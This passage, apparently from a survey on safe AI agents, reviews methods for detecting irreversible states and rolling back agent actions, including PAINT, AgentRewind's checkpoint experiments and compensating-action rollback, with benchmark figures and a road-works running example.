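On the mug and peg tasks, PAINT needed about one reset per 25,000 steps, far fewer than the method from Eysenbach's group. Safe-learning methods that require a label at every step used 200,000 labels in the maze and 3 million on the running task.

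In the maze, the classifier also marked almost everything away from the route to the goal as irreversible, including places that the agent could have left. This mistake helped by keeping the agent from wandering, but it would hinder an agent with many different jobs.

Xie and colleagues prove that the learned policy gets closer to the best one as the classifier improves, but the guarantee is weak for realistic errors. If rewards span a range of 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, a classifier that is off by at most 0.01 in every state could, according to the bound, reduce the agent's total reward by up to 200, when the most it could earn is 100. Xie and colleagues also warn that if an agent first gets stuck late in training, the classifier may mistake the new state for a reversible one and delay the call for help.

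The labelling shortcut spreads errors. If an inspector looks at the road at 16:00, sees no water and answers "reversible", the method gives that label to every earlier state, including the one in which the rubble went down the drain. Both methods suit damage that a person can recognise at a glance. Neither group had tried its method on a real robot.

### Checkpoints for software agents

Unlike a road, software can be restored exactly to an earlier state, because a program can save every file before an agent starts and put them all back afterwards. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory and state in agents built on language models, found rollback in 27 of the 435 works it covered, but none of them had measured how often recovery succeeds.

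Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) soon reported measurements in *AgentRewind*. Each time the language model makes a decision, their system saves a checkpoint of the agent's context (the text the model is working from) and the files in its workspace. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a short note on what went wrong. The system restores the context and files from that checkpoint and adds the note to the context, so the agent doesn't repeat the mistake.

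They tested it on 82 engineering assignments, each with between 5 and 12 requirements that the agent had to meet together. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of them when it simply carried on after errors and 87.8% when it could rewind. Leaving out any part of the system undid most or all of the gain:

| Version | Assignments completed |
|---|---|
| Carry on without rewinding | 62.2% |
| Rewind context and files, keep the note | 87.8% |
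| Rewind the files but not the context | 65.9% |
| Rewind both, but without the note | 51.2% |
| Rewind the context but not the files | 43.9% |

If an agent forgets what it did but its changes stay on disk, it does worse than an agent that never rewinds. A road agent could have a similar problem if operators restarted it at 14:30 from a backup made before it poured concrete at 14:10, because it would have no record of the pour.

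The most direct measure of recovery comes from 50 runs that had already failed. Starting from identical copies of each failed state, agents that continued without rewinding rescued 4 runs, while agents that could rewind rescued 15, leaving 70% still failed. The comparison somewhat disadvantages continuing, because the researchers chose runs in which that approach had already failed.

One case shows why it matters how far back the agent goes. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model, had to repair a software library without changing six deliberately malformed test files, but it ran a tool with the wrong setting and overwrote them. When it carried on, it made new malformed files that didn't match the originals. When it started again from the beginning, it got the originals back but lost its repairs, and it failed in all 26 attempts. When it rewound to just before the mistake, it finished the job.

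In these tests, an automatic checker reported the first unmet requirement each time the agent submitted its work. Zhuang and colleagues list this dependence on outside checking as a limitation. Without it, an agent may never find out that it has something to undo. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a rollback tool that the agent calls on its own judgement, for instance when its actions repeat without progress or rest on an assumption it no longer believes. The agent has to give a reason, and the call itself can't change the environment. But an agent that has finished its task and blocked a drain shows neither of these signs of trouble.

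### Effects outside the workspace

AgentRewind restores only the files in one directory tree. It can't undo network requests, calls to outside services, or anything else that has left the workspace. *Planarian* (2026) extends rollback to outside services through compensating actions, operations that cancel earlier ones. The system saves a snapshot of the local files and records the agent's calls to other services. To roll back, it applies the compensating action for each call made since the snapshot, in reverse order, and then restores the files. If the road agent had hired a crew and then booked a bus diversion that depended on the crew, the system would cancel the diversion before the crew.

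Rollback is another form of offsetting, with the saved state as the baseline. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which compares such systems, notes that rollback depends on compensating actions existing and succeeding. If a rollback needs ten of these actions and each has a 0.98 probability of working, the probability that they all work is 0.82. A partial failure can leave a traffic diversion in place when there are no roadworks.

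Restoring a checkpoint can also cause harm. Suppose an agent orders concrete, rewinds to a point before the order, and orders it again. Its record shows one order, but two trucks arrive. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* identifies this as a general danger unless the system records which effects it has already released. One design it covers puts a separate service between the agent and the world. The service rejects outdated proposals and sends each approved effect through an outbox that ignores duplicates. The service could also enforce time limits on the agent's authority by checking them at the moment of release. For example, if the agent's permit ends at 15:00, the service could refuse a request for another closure that was sent at 14:59 but arrived at 15:01.

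Information is the hardest thing to take back, because deleting it does nothing about copies that other people may already have. In one assignment from Zhuang and colleagues' tests, staff have mistakenly saved passwords and keys in a project's shared history. The agent has to delete every trace of them, but also list them so that somebody can replace them. The history also holds some staff members' unfinished work, which survives only in old records that no current version points to. The agent has to rescue that work before purging the history, or it will be permanently lost.

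Changing a leaked password is a good compensating action because it makes the old password useless, but a leaked medical record has no good compensating action. Even if the agent deletes the message, asks the recipient to do the same, and restores every file in its workspace to the checkpoint, the recipient has still read the record. For effects like this, the outbox helps only before it sends the message, while a person can still refuse.
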